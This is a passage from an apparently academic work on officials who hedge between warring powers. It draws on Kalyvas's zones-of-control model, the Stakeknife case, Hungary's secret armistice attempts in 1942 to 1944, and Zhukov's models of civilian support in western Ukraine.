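The theory fits Wolff's case only in part, because his protection was secret. A Soviet colonel considering whether to approach the Americans in 1950 would not have known about the bargain, so it could not encourage him. Wolff's staff, the Swiss go-betweens and a few Allied officers did know, and they served as a very small court. Husmann acted much like a courtier with a grievance when he wrote to the prosecutor, testified for Wolff in 1948 and asked the Swiss government to set up a commission on the surrender. The government declined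 on grounds of neutrality. Wolff could also threaten to talk, which gave the Allies a reason to protect him even if they cared nothing for their reputation.

A public reward would have done more to attract future hedgers, but Darlan's case had shown how voters react to one. A challenger that answers to its public may therefore have to reward its most compromised helpers in secret, and so gain little credit with those it wants to recruit next. Dulles's circle also could not bind everyone who might later judge Wolff. The court that convicted him in 1964 belonged to West Germany, which had made him no promises and did not exist when he surrendered.

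## Serving two authorities: village officials and double agents in insurgencies

Karl Wolff had to cross a guarded frontier with a cover story to meet the Americans. In an irregular war, where guerrillas avoid open battle and hide among civilians, a village head can deal with both sides without leaving home, because government soldiers come by day and rebels come after dark. Either side may kill him for helping the other.

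In *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of his book on civil war, Kalyvas distinguishes between segmented sovereignty, where each side fully rules its own part of the country, and fragmented sovereignty, where both have limited power over the same part. Contact between an official and the enemy is easier when sovereignty is fragmented, because the enemy's tax collector already knows where the official lives, whereas an official in a segmented country needs a messenger and a route to reach the enemy.

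Neither side can easily tell who is helping whom. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968 made contact with insurgents. Rebels have similar trouble identifying spies. Between 1942 and 1944 the French resistance lost more people to betrayal in its own ranks than to German action. Soldiers and guerrillas therefore both depend on local people to identify the other side's helpers, and village officials usually know who they are.

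### Five zones of control

Kalyvas's model of violence starts from this need for information. Selective violence, which targets people for what they have done, deters others from doing the same. Indiscriminate violence, such as shelling a whole village, tends to drive survivors to the other side if that side can protect them. But an armed group can be selective only if somebody gives it names, and most people will inform only where they expect to survive doing so. Kalyvas (2012), in *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, divides territory into five zones, from full government control to full rebel control.

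| Zone | Who rules | Who can safely inform | What Kalyvas expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government, fully | Anyone who reports to the government | Few people help the rebels, so the government has little reason to kill |
| 2 | Mostly the government | Most people who report to the government, though the rebels still visit | Some people help the rebels, neighbours report them, and the government kills selectively |
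| 3 | Both about equally | Almost nobody | Many people help both sides, and neither side learns enough to kill them selectively |
| 4 | Mostly the rebels | Most people who report to the rebels | Some people help the government, neighbours report them, and the rebels kill selectively |
| 5 | The rebels, fully | Anyone who reports to the rebels | Few people help the government, which may bomb or shell the village |

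Suppose a farmer knows that his neighbour carries messages for the rebels. In zone 2 he can tell the police, because even if the neighbour's family guesses who talked, the rebels come too rarely to retaliate easily. In zone 3 the family can tell the rebels the same evening, so the farmer keeps quiet. Villages where dealing with both sides is most common should therefore be among those with the fewest killings for it.

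Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, reduce the argument to a short game between an armed group and a villager who may help its enemy. Let $\alpha$ be the group's control, from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that it identifies the right person. The villager gains $r$ if his help gets through and loses 1 if the group kills him, so he helps when

$$(1-\alpha)\,r \ge \alpha, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \alpha \le \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

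The group loses $s$ if the help gets through, and a further $c$ if it kills the wrong person. It prefers killing its suspects to releasing them when

$$(1-\alpha)(s+c) < s, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \alpha > \frac{c}{s+c}.$$

The group kills only when its control is between the two thresholds, which are 0.6 and 0.8 with the invented values $s = 0.3$, $c = 0.45$ and $r = 4$. By the same calculation, its enemy kills only when the group's control is between 0.2 and 0.4. Neither side kills in the middle of the range or at either end, as in Kalyvas's five zones.

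A value of 4 for $r$ is strange, though, because it means that a successful favour to the rebels is worth four times as much to the villager as his life. For the middle to stay quiet while killings can still occur above it, $r$ must be greater than 1, because in the game a group with half the control picks the right person half the time. In Kalyvas's account, the group's accuracy at that point is close to zero because nobody will talk, and the middle then stays quiet even if villagers value their lives highly. The prediction therefore depends more on whether the neighbours are silent than on how many soldiers each side has.

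### The Argolid and later tests

Kalyvas tested the model in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece. After Italy's surrender in September 1943, the Germans and their Greek auxiliaries fought a Communist-led resistance there for control of the villages. He used court records and interviews with survivors to reconstruct the history of 61 villages up to the German withdrawal a year later. He estimated which zone each village was in at successive dates, and distinguished selective killings, which targeted chosen individuals, from mass reprisals. The selective killings clustered where one side had most but not all of the control, and few occurred in evenly contested villages.

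This evidence is good, but it comes from a small place, and Kalyvas himself calls the setting limited. Many witnesses were describing events from half a century earlier, and the same researcher judged both who had controlled a village and why people had died there.

Vietnam allowed a much larger test, because American advisers had regularly rated how much control the government had over each of thousands of hamlets. Kalyvas reports that the Vietcong killed selectively far more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than anywhere else. The government's side bombed and shelled most heavily where Vietcong control was total, and contested hamlets saw relatively little of either kind of violence.

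Other studies fit less well. Gonzalo Vargas found that paramilitaries in the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja killed selectively even in neighbourhoods that the guerrillas nearly controlled. They got the names of their targets mainly from guerrilla defectors, so they did not need residents to risk informing. Ravi Bhavnani, Dan Miodownik and Hyun Jin Choi found that Israel used selective violence more in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled, which they attribute to the quality of Israeli information.

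Rex Douglass found that the South Vietnamese government, too, killed selectively more often than the model predicts in contested and partly rebel-held areas. Communities that gave it more information suffered more selective violence but less indiscriminate violence. Some villagers may have informed on a neighbour to save the village from bombing. This makes dealing with both sides in a contested area more dangerous, because neighbours' silence protects a person only while the armed groups have no better source of information.

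Kikuta and colleagues object that Kalyvas takes control as given, when armed groups often settle it between themselves, openly or tacitly. In data on African conflicts from 2019 to 2023, 34 percent of territorial transfers happened without violence. A group is more willing to share a village, instead of fighting for all of it, if it expects to be good at killing informers there. Partly controlled villages are then ones where killing was likely to work anyway, so simple comparisons of villages, including Kalyvas's comparison in Greece, exaggerate the effect of partial control. This objection would not by itself make the effect disappear.

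### What the model leaves out about officials

In the payoff model, officials hedge sooner when the risk of detection is low. If Kalyvas is right about zone 3, a village head there runs little risk of a neighbour reporting him to his superiors, so the model predicts that he will hedge almost regardless of what he thinks of the war.

But the model is about ordinary villagers, who can hide what they do. Everybody knows who the village head is, so the rebels can find him without an informer. He therefore has to reach some understanding with them, resign, or leave. If nobody talks, the government may not find out about his dealings with the rebels.

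The model also allows an armed group few options with a suspect besides killing him or letting him go. In practice a group may want an official to keep serving its enemy, because he can collect grain, issue papers and hear when the next patrol is due. His neighbours may also want him to stay in his post. If he can persuade each side to spare the village, they would lose a protector by denouncing him, so they have a reason besides fear to keep silent.

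### Village heads in occupied China

In North China during the Second World War, village officials who served both sides were common enough that the Communists called their administrations "two-faced" governments. In 1941 and 1942 the Japanese army covered the plains with blockhouses. Each garrison required the surrounding villages to appoint heads who would deliver grain and labourers and report any Communists. The Communists could no longer hold many of these villages, but their cadres still came at night, wanting grain and information.

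A careful village head could report Communist cadres after they had left, when the information was accurate but no longer useful. Some villages kept two heads, one to deal with the Japanese and another to deal with the Communists. This arrangement was expensive for the other villagers, who paid taxes to both sides.

The Communists distinguished between village heads who really served the Japanese and merely humoured the resistance, those who tried to satisfy both, and those who served the resistance behind a Japanese front. They described the last group as having a white skin and a red heart, and encouraged their own supporters to become heads of this kind. By the definitions used here, a head who gave up grain to whoever demanded it was fence-sitting. One who sent the cadres an unrequested warning of a Japanese sweep was hedging, and a Communist who had taken the post on instructions was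 a secret defector from the start.

A Japanese officer at the blockhouse would have seen much the same behaviour from all of these village heads. The Communists could tell them apart more easily because they could compare what a head gave with what he could have given. But a head who leaned towards the Japanese in a bad year might lean towards the Communists when the garrison shrank, so the categories probably described a village's situation as much as the head's convictions.

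### Hamlet officials in South Vietnam

Hamlet chiefs in South Vietnam worked under a government that was strongest during the day. The Vietcong killed many of them, and others slept in the nearest outpost or town. When American advisers rated a hamlet's security, they asked, among other things, whether its chief slept at home.

A chief who did sleep at home might have been brave, well guarded, or on terms with the Vietcong. In the village of Binh Nghia, the government militia ruled by day while the Vietcong collected taxes at night. Kikuta and colleagues quote Bing West, a former marine who wrote a history of the village, on the rules that both sides kept as long as it suited them. West thought "deterrence" a better word for this than "accommodation", since either side could have retaliated if the other broke the rules. An official in such a village had less reason to hide his dealings with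 the Vietcong, because the militia that might have arrested him had its own understanding with them.

The Vietcong asked for much less where the government was stronger. Kalyvas found that one or two secret collaborators in a government hamlet satisfied them, which makes sense if they mainly wanted information. One person near the hamlet office could tell them when patrols left and who had been talking to the police. A third or fourth source would have added little and could have betrayed the others.

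A government could thus win over nearly every family in a hamlet and still have no secrets there. It would also struggle to identify the informant, who was likely to be someone who attended every meeting and did his job. Because the Vietcong needed few informants, an official who was thinking of hedging had little to offer them once they had a good source in the hamlet office.

### How services recruit and test double agents

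Armed powers also plant double agents. According to a 1983 count cited in *A Theory of Irregular War I*, the Communist government of Afghanistan had 1,300 agents inside insurgent units.

People become double agents in several ways. Some volunteer, and others agree after the enemy has caught them and offered a choice between cooperation and prison, or worse. Others are loyal men who report the enemy's attempt to recruit them, and their own side tells them to accept.

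His handler then has to find out which side he is working for. The handler usually asks him questions he already knows the answers to, compares his reports with other sources, and sees whether operations that only the agent knew about go wrong. Most of these tests fail if the enemy, like the Soviet services Begoum described, is willing to give up true information. In 2009 Jordanian intelligence arrested a doctor, Humam al-Balawi, who had been writing for jihadist websites, and sent him to Pakistan to spy on al-Qaeda. He sent back evidence that he had reached its leaders, which was convincing because he really had reached them and they were helping him. In December he arrived for his first meeting with the CIA, at a base in Khost, Afghanistan, and blew himself up, killing seven CIA officers and contractors.

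Insurgents use cruder methods to find informers. *Operation Kenova Northern Ireland 'Stakeknife' Legacy Investigation* (Boutcher, 2024) describes how the Provisional IRA, the main republican armed group in Northern Ireland, routinely questioned people whom the police had arrested and released. Its Internal Security Unit vetted recruits, looked for leaks after failed operations, and tortured suspects until they confessed, sometimes after falsely promising to spare them. Boutcher found that some of those it killed had never worked for the security forces, and that accusers were sometimes settling a quarrel or getting rid of a lover's partner. Because nearly everyone confesses under such treatment, confessions cannot separate the guilty from the innocent, and the interrogators gain great power over those they question.

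A good double agent does real work for both sides, so each can believe the agent is loyal to it. In 1944 Germany awarded the Iron Cross to Juan Pujol García, a Spaniard it believed was running a large spy network in Britain. Britain, which had been writing his reports with him, also gave him a medal. Pujol's network was imaginary, so his work led to few deaths, but an agent inside a violent organisation may have to hurt people to remain there.

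### Stakeknife

Stakeknife was the code name of a British Army agent in the IRA who took part in interrogations by its Internal Security Unit. Operation Kenova, an independent police investigation, spent nine years on the case, first under Jon Boutcher and then under Sir Iain Livingstone. In 2003 newspapers identified the agent as Freddie Scappaticci, who denied it under oath and died in 2023. The British government's policy is to neither confirm nor deny such claims.

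According to Operation Kenova's *Kenova Final Report* (2025), the Army began to cultivate Stakeknife in the late 1970s. He seems to have agreed at first because he faced possible prosecution or wanted money. His file also lists a wish for the conflict to end, discontent with the IRA's leaders and a desire to protect his family. He told the soldiers who approached him that he had wanted to help for some time but had not known how to make contact. (A recruit has every reason to say this, and his recruiters have every reason to write it down.)

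The Army's agent-handling unit, the Force Research Unit, soon set up a separate office for him, known as the Rat Hole, with a telephone line staffed at all hours. Over about a decade he met his handlers every seven or eight days on average. Kenova recovered 3,517 reports based on his information, 377 of them from one period of eighteen months.

That adds up to nearly 500 meetings. If each had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure, the total risk would have been almost 40 percent, which few officials hedging on their own would accept. Stakeknife's handlers could reduce the risk in ways a lone official cannot. They gave him several code numbers so that nobody could piece his reports together, and kept the most sensitive reports off the computer. Witnesses told Kenova that the unit also gave him a false alibi. Twice, while the police wanted him for conspiracy to murder and false imprisonment,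 his handlers flew him out on holiday in military aircraft.

They also protected Stakeknife by not using what he told them. In one case he gave them the date, time and place of a planned abduction, but the police received the information only after the IRA had murdered the victim. In another, the police knew when and where the IRA would seize a man but judged that the IRA would not harm him, and did not warn him. A surveillance team was watching the first house the IRA took him to, but its superiors stood it down, and he died. In discussing a different captive, the unit considered Stakeknife more important than the victim. Army officers told Kenova that acting on intelligence was the job of the police Special Branch, whose officers said that the Army's restrictions on the reports had limited what they could do.

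The police rescued at least one captive with Stakeknife's help. But Operation Kenova's *Final Report* states that the investigation's files for prosecutors implicated him in 14 murders and the abduction of 15 other people. The prosecutors brought no case based on these files. Scappaticci had died before they reached their decisions, and the Ministry of Defence had destroyed most of the original records.

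Former soldiers used to claim that Stakeknife saved hundreds of lives. The Force Research Unit reached such figures by estimating how many people a captured weapon might have killed. Boutcher puts the number of identifiable people saved between the high single figures and the low double figures, and thinks more people than that probably died because Stakeknife was kept in place. He adds that the larger claim was never plausible, since more than a handful of rescues would have led the IRA to the source of the leak. If an agent stays in place for years, his handlers have therefore probably seldom used his best information.

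### Who controlled him?

The Army believed Stakeknife was its agent inside the IRA's security unit, while the IRA believed he was a capable interrogator, and both had good reason. A single interrogation produced a confession for the IRA and a detailed report for the Army, so an observer could not have told from it which side he preferred. Kenova found that in one case he himself sought the decision to execute from members of the IRA's ruling council.

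MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, had doubts early on. It recorded that the police considered him "an unreliable, mercenary petty criminal", and that he often failed to give advance warning of IRA activities. A handler might expect this of a man acting in his own interest. MI5's surviving files show that it knew his identity from the outset and helped set his tasks, although a former head of the service had said it learned of him only when it had to resettle him. MI5 gave many of these files to Kenova only in 2024.

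Stakeknife also sometimes ignored instructions. When the authorities first moved him to Great Britain, he went back to Belfast without telling them, and they found out when somebody saw him driving there. Operation Kenova concluded that neither the Army nor MI5 seemed able to control him effectively. The Army had some control, in Begoum's sense, over what he did, but often chose not to use it.

Stakeknife still differed from an official who hedges, who decides what to give and when, and is rewarded only if the challenger wins. Stakeknife's handlers gave him tasks and paid him throughout, from about an average wage to tens of thousands of pounds. Because his income hardly depended on who would win, he had little need to estimate the odds, which are central to an official's decision to hedge. The conflict ended in 1998 in a settlement without a victor.

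Stakeknife was also less free to stop than a hedger who loses his nerve, who can go quiet and hope that the challenger forgets him. When Stakeknife complained of strain in the 1990s and seemed reluctant to go on, the Army told him that his work was unfinished and that "the loss would be felt throughout the intelligence world". The Army did not have to threaten him, because it held years of recordings and reports, and he would have known what the IRA did to informers.

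In return, the state promised him secrecy. The UK Government (2025) argued that identifying agents could put national security at risk, which in Myerson's terms is a concern for its reputation among potential recruits. Kenova replied that recruits already know they could be exposed, and that it had seen no sign of harm to recruitment after officials confirmed the names of other agents from the conflict. Kenova's argument seems right for a man who is dead and whom most people in Belfast think they can name. In February 2026 the Northern Ireland Affairs Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, also asked for the name in *Operation Kenova* (2026). The government told RTÉ News that it could not yet respond, partly because of continuing litigation.

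## How the power in office detects, punishes or tolerates hedging

The Provisional IRA tortured and killed members it suspected of informing. A government that suspects its own officials usually has more options. It can watch them and act before they do, punish them or their families, make them commit crimes that the challenger won't forgive, or leave them alone. Each response stops some hedging but can also push people towards the challenger.

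### Watching Hungary, 1942 to 1944

Hungary joined Germany's war against the Soviet Union in 1941. Germany stands in for the incumbent here, as it did with Italy. In March 1942 the regent, Admiral Miklós Horthy, appointed Miklós Kállay, an opponent of Nazism, as prime minister.

As Fenyvesi recounts in *Official Enemies, Secret Allies Part I*, Kállay's emissaries approached the British that summer in Turkey, Portugal and Sweden. They met only junior officials, and the British told Moscow about each meeting. Hungary could expect "neither sympathy nor mercy" while its soldiers fought any of the Allies. In April 1943 Kállay suggested to Mussolini that Italy and Hungary leave the war together. Mussolini never answered, but he didn't tell Hitler either.

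In September 1943, just after Italy's surrender, the British ambassador to Turkey met a young Hungarian diplomat, László Veress, on a boat in the Sea of Marmara. They agreed that Hungary would surrender unconditionally but announce it only when Allied troops reached its frontier. This let Kállay commit himself while doing little that Germany would notice. The Western armies never came close enough for him to carry out the agreement.

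The Hungarian general staff opened another channel that month, to the American OSS in Istanbul. Its envoy, Lieutenant Colonel Ottó Hatz, took home a radio transmitter in the diplomatic bag. To show that the American government stood behind the contact, a station in Algiers broadcast "Sincérité avant tout" ("sincerity above all") on 13 October. Budapest radio answered the next evening with an item about Hungary's success at a Turkish trade fair.

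Kállay also had his foreign ministry talk separately to Allen Dulles's office in Bern. Fenyvesi, in *Official Enemies, Secret Allies Part III*, calls this a mistake because the Germans were bound to learn something from so many couriers and cables. András György, the smuggler who had brought Hatz to the Americans, probably also kept the Germans informed. The Gestapo had drawn up 66 charges against Hungary's head of military intelligence, Gyula Kádár, by the time it arrested him in April 1944. The former defence minister Vilmos Nagy concluded in his memoir, *Fateful Years 1938–1945* (Hungarian Review, 2019), that the Germans must have had informants close to the chief of staff.

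Germany had little need of informants to see that Kállay was leaning towards leaving the war. Edmund Veesenmayer, a troubleshooter for the German Foreign Office, visited Budapest in March and November 1943 and talked mainly to right-wing politicians. *Edmund Veesenmayer on Horthy and Hungary* (Dreisziger 1996) reprints his 1945 interrogation by the Americans. In it he said he had reported that Kállay would leave the war at the first opportunity, and later that Hungary would be out within a year. The foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, rebuked him for criticising Hitler's policy, and even good surveillance is of limited use to a ruler whose ministers punish people for reporting its findings. Veesenmayer was a prisoner when he gave this account and had every reason to look perceptive, but Hitler did later choose him to run Hungary.

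### The occupation

Hitler warned Horthy about Kállay in April 1943, but nothing changed. German staffs prepared a plan to occupy Hungary, Operation Margarethe, and waited. In February 1944 Horthy asked for his divisions back from the Eastern Front, which the Red Army was pushing towards Hungary. In mid-March three American officers parachuted into Hungary.

On 18 March Hitler received Horthy at Klessheim, near Salzburg, and accused his government of negotiating with the enemy. According to Nagy's memoir, Horthy denied it and gave his word that Hungary would not abandon Germany while he was regent. Hitler replied that his troops were already on their way and showed Horthy a document stating that he had consented. Horthy pushed it aside. German troops crossed the border as his train took him home, and the Hungarian authorities received an order from the train not to resist. By the time he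 reached Budapest, the Germans held it. Kállay escaped to the Turkish embassy, and the Gestapo arrested the interior minister and many other politicians.

The invitation had drawn Horthy, the one man who could have ordered the army to fight, away from the capital on the crucial day. He stayed in office afterwards, so officials could obey the Germans without feeling they had changed masters. Germany then filled the posts that any later attempt to change sides would depend on. The ambassador to Berlin, Döme Sztójay, became prime minister, and after five days of argument Horthy accepted Germany's candidate for chief of staff.

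Kállay had refused to deport Hungary's Jews. Between May and July 1944 the Hungarian gendarmerie and Adolf Eichmann's SS staff deported about 437,000 of them, and the SS murdered most of them at Auschwitz. When an incumbent power acts against a hedging government, it can do the most harm to people who had no part in the hedging.

The Allies may have wanted Germany to act. Borhi (2024), in *Az Egyesült Államok és Magyarország német megszállása* ("The United States and the German Occupation of Hungary"), argues from American sources that the British and Americans knew Hitler had discovered the talks. In his view, they meant to provoke an occupation that would draw German divisions away from Normandy, whatever it did to Hungary. Fenyvesi gives more weight to the OSS officers who seriously planned to land near Budapest. Both could be right, since planners in Washington did not have to tell their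 officers in Istanbul what the talks were for. Borhi's argument suggests that a challenger may not want to keep the secret as much as the person hedging usually assumes.

### Horthy tries again

At the end of August Horthy replaced Sztójay with General Géza Lakatos, and on 11 October his envoys in Moscow signed a preliminary armistice. The SD had learned that Horthy's son Miklós was in touch with the Allies. On 15 October its men lured him to a meeting with a supposed agent of the Yugoslav leader Tito and kidnapped him.

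At about noon Horthy told Veesenmayer that he would ask the Allies for terms. A second German envoy spent 45 minutes talking him out of it, while Budapest radio was already announcing the request. The Germans seized the radio station that day and prepared to storm the castle at six the next morning. Before they attacked, Horthy resigned and accepted Ferenc Szálasi, leader of the fascist Arrow Cross party, as prime minister, on condition that his son could join him. Veesenmayer promised this, but Hitler refused to release the son, who rejoined his family only after the war.

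Hungarian Conservative attributes the failure to resistance from some army officers, organisational mistakes and pre-emptive action by the Nazi secret service. These causes were connected. Germany had helped choose the army's leaders, and if Veesenmayer is right, Lakatos knew nothing of the contacts and so could not prepare for a break. As in Rome a year earlier, people who would have to carry out the plan had not been told of it.

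Germany's pre-emption largely worked. It kept an ally that was producing about 800,000 tons of oil a year and stopped Hungary from changing sides as Italy had. But the occupation tied up troops, and the new Hungarian governments could do little without German supervision.

### Punishing the family

The threat of punishment does little to deter an official who expects to die anyway or to reach the enemy's lines, but his family usually stays behind and can be punished instead. After Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb failed to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944, the regime applied *Sippenhaft*, its term for the liability of kin. Himmler told Nazi party leaders that the Stauffenberg family would be wiped out to its last member.

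The regime did less than he had threatened. The Gestapo arrested wives, parents, siblings and cousins of the conspirators and moved many of them between prisons and concentration camps. It took dozens of their children to a home at Bad Sachsa, in the Harz mountains, and gave them new surnames. Most of these relatives survived the war. Early in 1945 the high command extended the threat to the families of soldiers who committed treason as prisoners of war, since it could not punish the soldiers themselves while they were in captivity.

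A threat to a man's family may also make relatives plead with him to stay out of trouble. But it doesn't stop everyone. Wolff went on negotiating after Himmler had taken charge of his wife and children. In November 1944 Hatz, the Hungarian envoy, flew across the front to the Red Army with his country's defence plans, and the Arrow Cross sent several of his relatives to a concentration camp. The Soviets later imprisoned him as a German spy. Nobody can count the officers who held back because of their families, so these cases don't show how often the threat works.

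It also punishes people whom the incumbent knows to be innocent. When a brother who has served loyally is punished, he and his friends see that his service did not protect him.

### Which way fear pushes people

In western Ukraine in the 1940s, Soviet police and nationalist guerrillas both punished villagers for helping the other side. In *An Epidemic Model of Violence and Public Support in Civil War*, Zhukov (2013) asks which side such violence pushes uncommitted people toward. In his model, people join a side through contact with its existing supporters, a little like catching an infection.

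Each side $j$ has a share of control $\theta_j$ and chooses a level of punishment $\rho_j$, either 0 or 1. The less control it has, the more often it hits bystanders, so the harm it does them is $h_j = (1-\theta_j)\rho_j$. Neutral people then join the insurgents and the government at the rates

$$\mu_I = \beta h_G + (1-\beta)h_I, \qquad \mu_G = \beta h_I + (1-\beta)h_G.$$

People "balance" if $\beta = 1$, joining the side that hurts them less, and "bandwagon" if $\beta = 0$, joining the side that hurts them more. Suppose the government has three quarters of the control and both sides punish. The government then does 0.25 units of harm to bystanders, and the insurgents do 0.75. People who balance join the government at three times the rate they join the insurgents, and people who bandwagon do the reverse. The same violence can therefore help either side, and neither knows beforehand which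 side it will help.

Zhukov compares the model with Soviet police records of 7,132 violent events between 1943 and 1950. From 1944 the guerrillas, by then the weaker side, attacked suspected collaborators, and 74 percent of their attacks hit civilians. The attacks seem to have worked at first. Voluntary surrenders fell from 32 percent of all guerrillas killed, captured or surrendered in 1945 to 16 percent in 1946. Some district administrations had fewer than half the staff they needed because local people were afraid to serve.

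In March 1946 police reports began to describe villagers who refused the guerrillas food and helped find them. The police recruited more informants and became more selective. In autumn 1947 they deported 26,644 guerrilla families, or 76,192 people, although a family could often avoid deportation if its guerrilla surrendered. The insurgency was beaten by the end of 1949.

Zhukov interprets this as a shift from bandwagoning to balancing. That is plausible, but the data are counts of violent acts and don't measure loyalty directly, and he infers the shift partly from reports that policemen wrote for their superiors. Villagers may also have helped the Soviets simply because the Soviets were winning.

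Zhukov's later paper, *One-Sided Violence in Two-Sided Wars* (2026), suggests why fear might push people in different directions. Like Kalyvas, he expects selective punishment to win people over and indiscriminate punishment to drive them to the other side.

Zhukov tests this with an index of how much more likely one-sided Soviet violence in a district was to continue into the next month than one-sided guerrilla violence. The index is 0.25 in the most selective fifth of Ukrainian districts and 0.14 in the least selective, where more than 93 percent of Soviet violence fell on civilians. Soviet violence was therefore more likely to continue even there. Zhukov's explanation is that a power with men and supplies from elsewhere can keep fighting even if local people hate it. These results again concern who kept using violence, so they support his account of civilians only indirectly.

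If the argument carries over to officials, an incumbent that arrests a whole department because one clerk wrote to the enemy should expect the other clerks to start looking for protection. Punishing only the guilty may not prevent this if their colleagues don't know they were guilty. In April 1944 the Germans had the Hungarian chief of staff, Ferenc Szombathelyi, dismissed. He had set up the channel to the Americans, but to a colleague who did not know this, the Germans seemed to have turned on a friend. Nagy's memoir treats the dismissal as a warning to every pro-German officer that loyalty earned nothing.

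### Forced complicity

An incumbent can also influence how an official expects the challenger to treat him. In the early 1980s the Guatemalan army, which was fighting left-wing guerrillas in the highlands, made village men serve in civil patrols. Many of these men had recently fed or sheltered guerrillas, so arming them was risky. In some places the army left the patrolmen unarmed until they had shed guerrilla blood.

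The killing was a test of loyalty, but it also changed the patrolman's position. Before the killing, he could have told the guerrillas that the army had forced him to march about with a machete. Afterwards he had to fear their revenge, so he needed the army to win, and hedging was no longer worthwhile even if nobody was watching him.

The method leads to the deaths of people who have nothing to do with the war, because a frightened man can pass the test by killing a neighbour and calling him a guerrilla. It also leaves the incumbent with followers who can't surrender, which is a problem if it later wants to negotiate. The challenger can undo much of the effect by announcing that it will pardon men who killed under orders.

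Governments have reasoned in the same way. In March 1943 Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, wrote in his diary that a movement that has burned its bridges fights harder than one that can still retreat. He was referring to the persecution of the Jews. Yet shared guilt did not keep Hungary on Germany's side. Its regent, Miklós Horthy, had let the deportations begin, but he halted them in July 1944 and asked for an armistice in October.

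### Leaving a known contact in place

Hitler suspected Kállay for at least eleven months before he acted. One reason to wait is that some people are hard to replace. Veesenmayer had advised that any change in Hungary must come through Horthy, because the governing class depended on him. Hitler wanted to arrest Horthy at Klessheim, but Nagy's memoir repeats Szombathelyi's account of persuading him that the scandal would lose him Hungary for good and delight the Allied press. Leaving Horthy in office made the occupation easy, but seven months later Horthy used the office to ask for an armistice.

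An incumbent may also want to use the channel for its own purposes. Himmler let the lawyer Carl Langbehn sound out the Allies, and Hitler let Wolff continue his talks with Dulles after hearing a version of them. Hatz had a similar arrangement with Otto Wagner, an old friend who headed German military intelligence in Sofia. Fenyvesi reports that Hatz told Wagner he was going to Istanbul to penetrate Allied intelligence, and that Wagner urged him to go ahead.

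On 22 February 1944 Hatz brought the Americans word that Hungary agreed in principle to cooperate. Four days later he told Wagner that the talks had failed and that he had orders to break them off. When the Gestapo arrested Hatz in the spring, Wagner flew to Budapest and cleared him. So Wagner had tolerated Hatz's contact with the Americans to learn about it, and Hatz had used this tolerance to mislead him.

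The arrangement hurt Hatz too. Dulles received the cables about these conversations from his best German source, and OSS headquarters decided that Hatz was a traitor. Fenyvesi argues convincingly that Hatz was deceiving the Germans about the talks. But according to several American studies, he probably betrayed an Austrian resistance group, whose leader the Gestapo executed.

Exposure can also make a regime look weak. In October 1944 two generals offered Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, whom Hitler suspected of involvement in the July plot, a choice between a trial and poison, and told him his family would be safe if he took the poison. He took it, and the government announced that he had died of his wounds and gave him a state funeral. The announcement kept Germans from learning that their most famous general was under suspicion, but it also hid the penalty for conspiracy from officers who believed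 it.

### Harsh penalties and people already compromised

Severe punishment deters the first contact, but it has a different effect on an official who has already made one. In the payoff model, with $r$ at 60 and a 20 percent risk of detection, raising the penalty for a secret contact from 20 points (such as a demotion) to 100 (prison or death) moves the point at which officials start to hedge from $p \approx 0.35$ to $p \approx 0.59$.

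Now take an official who sent a message last year. The police have just arrested his courier, and he thinks there is a 60 percent chance they will catch him too. He thinks the two sides are equally likely to win, so $p$ is 0.5 and open defection is worth 0. If he stays and isn't caught, he can expect 80. With the mild penalty, staying is worth $0.4 \times 80 - 0.6 \times 20 = 20$, so he stays. With the harsh one, it is worth $0.4 \times 80 - 0.6 \times 100 = -28$, so he defects to the challenger and takes everything he knows with him.

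This is why incumbents are tempted to use officials' families as hostages. Suppose the incumbent would also punish the official's relatives, which lowers the official's payoff by another 100 points whether the police catch him or he flees. Staying is then worth −88 and defecting −100, so he stays. He might still get his family out before defecting.

An amnesty offers him another way out. If he confesses and the incumbent keeps its word, he is a loyal official again, which is worth 50. If the incumbent breaks its word, he gets −100. Confessing then beats defecting as long as he thinks the promise has at least a two in three chance of holding. A government known for killing people who confess will struggle to persuade him that it does. A standing amnesty also makes the first contact safer, since officials can hedge now and confess when the police get close. A single offer with a deadline would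 encourage less of this hedging.

Most experience with amnesties comes from guerrillas who surrender, not officials who confess. In western Ukraine, the Soviets severely threatened guerrillas' families but let the men avert the threat by surrendering, and they turned many of those who did into informants. But voluntary surrenders had become rarer in 1946, when the guerrillas could still take revenge. An official who has secretly been in contact with a challenger may likewise fear its revenge if his confession exposes its couriers.

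Confessions can also be false. Hatz told Wagner about his American contacts before anyone accused him, but left out the agreement he was negotiating. His disclosure helped get him out of a Gestapo prison. To benefit from an amnesty for disclosure, an incumbent needs an independent way to check the story, such as a go-between who has confessed separately. Otherwise an official can admit to a harmless version of his contacts and continue them with permission.

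## When hedging turns into open commitment

An official who neither confesses nor gets caught may hedge for a few weeks or for more than twenty years. Some hedgers eventually commit to the challenger in public. Others never do, and they are much harder for historians to find. In Venezuela, Vice-President Delcy Rodríguez had reportedly been reassuring the United States in secret, and she openly offered to cooperate with it the day after American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Several English politicians of the 1690s kept in touch with an exiled king for years and never went over to him.

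### Venezuelan contacts that came to nothing

American officials had been talking to people inside Maduro's government and army for years. Fortune's *Trump Administration Met Venezuela Military Coup Plotters* (2018) cites a New York Times report that U.S. officials met Venezuelan officers at least three times and then decided not to help them overthrow Maduro.

In July 2019 Diosdado Cabello, the most powerful man in Venezuela after Maduro, met in Caracas with someone close to the first Trump administration. According to an Associated Press (AP) story in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, an American official said that Maduro's allies wanted guarantees against prosecution if they gave in to demands to remove him. The official added that Washington would never put Cabello in Maduro's place and wanted the contact to worsen the "knife fight" among the president's followers. An opposition politician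 told the AP that the defence and interior ministers were also in indirect contact, but The Christian Science Monitor's *In Venezuela, secret U.S. talks and crumbling alliances* notes that the AP could not verify this.

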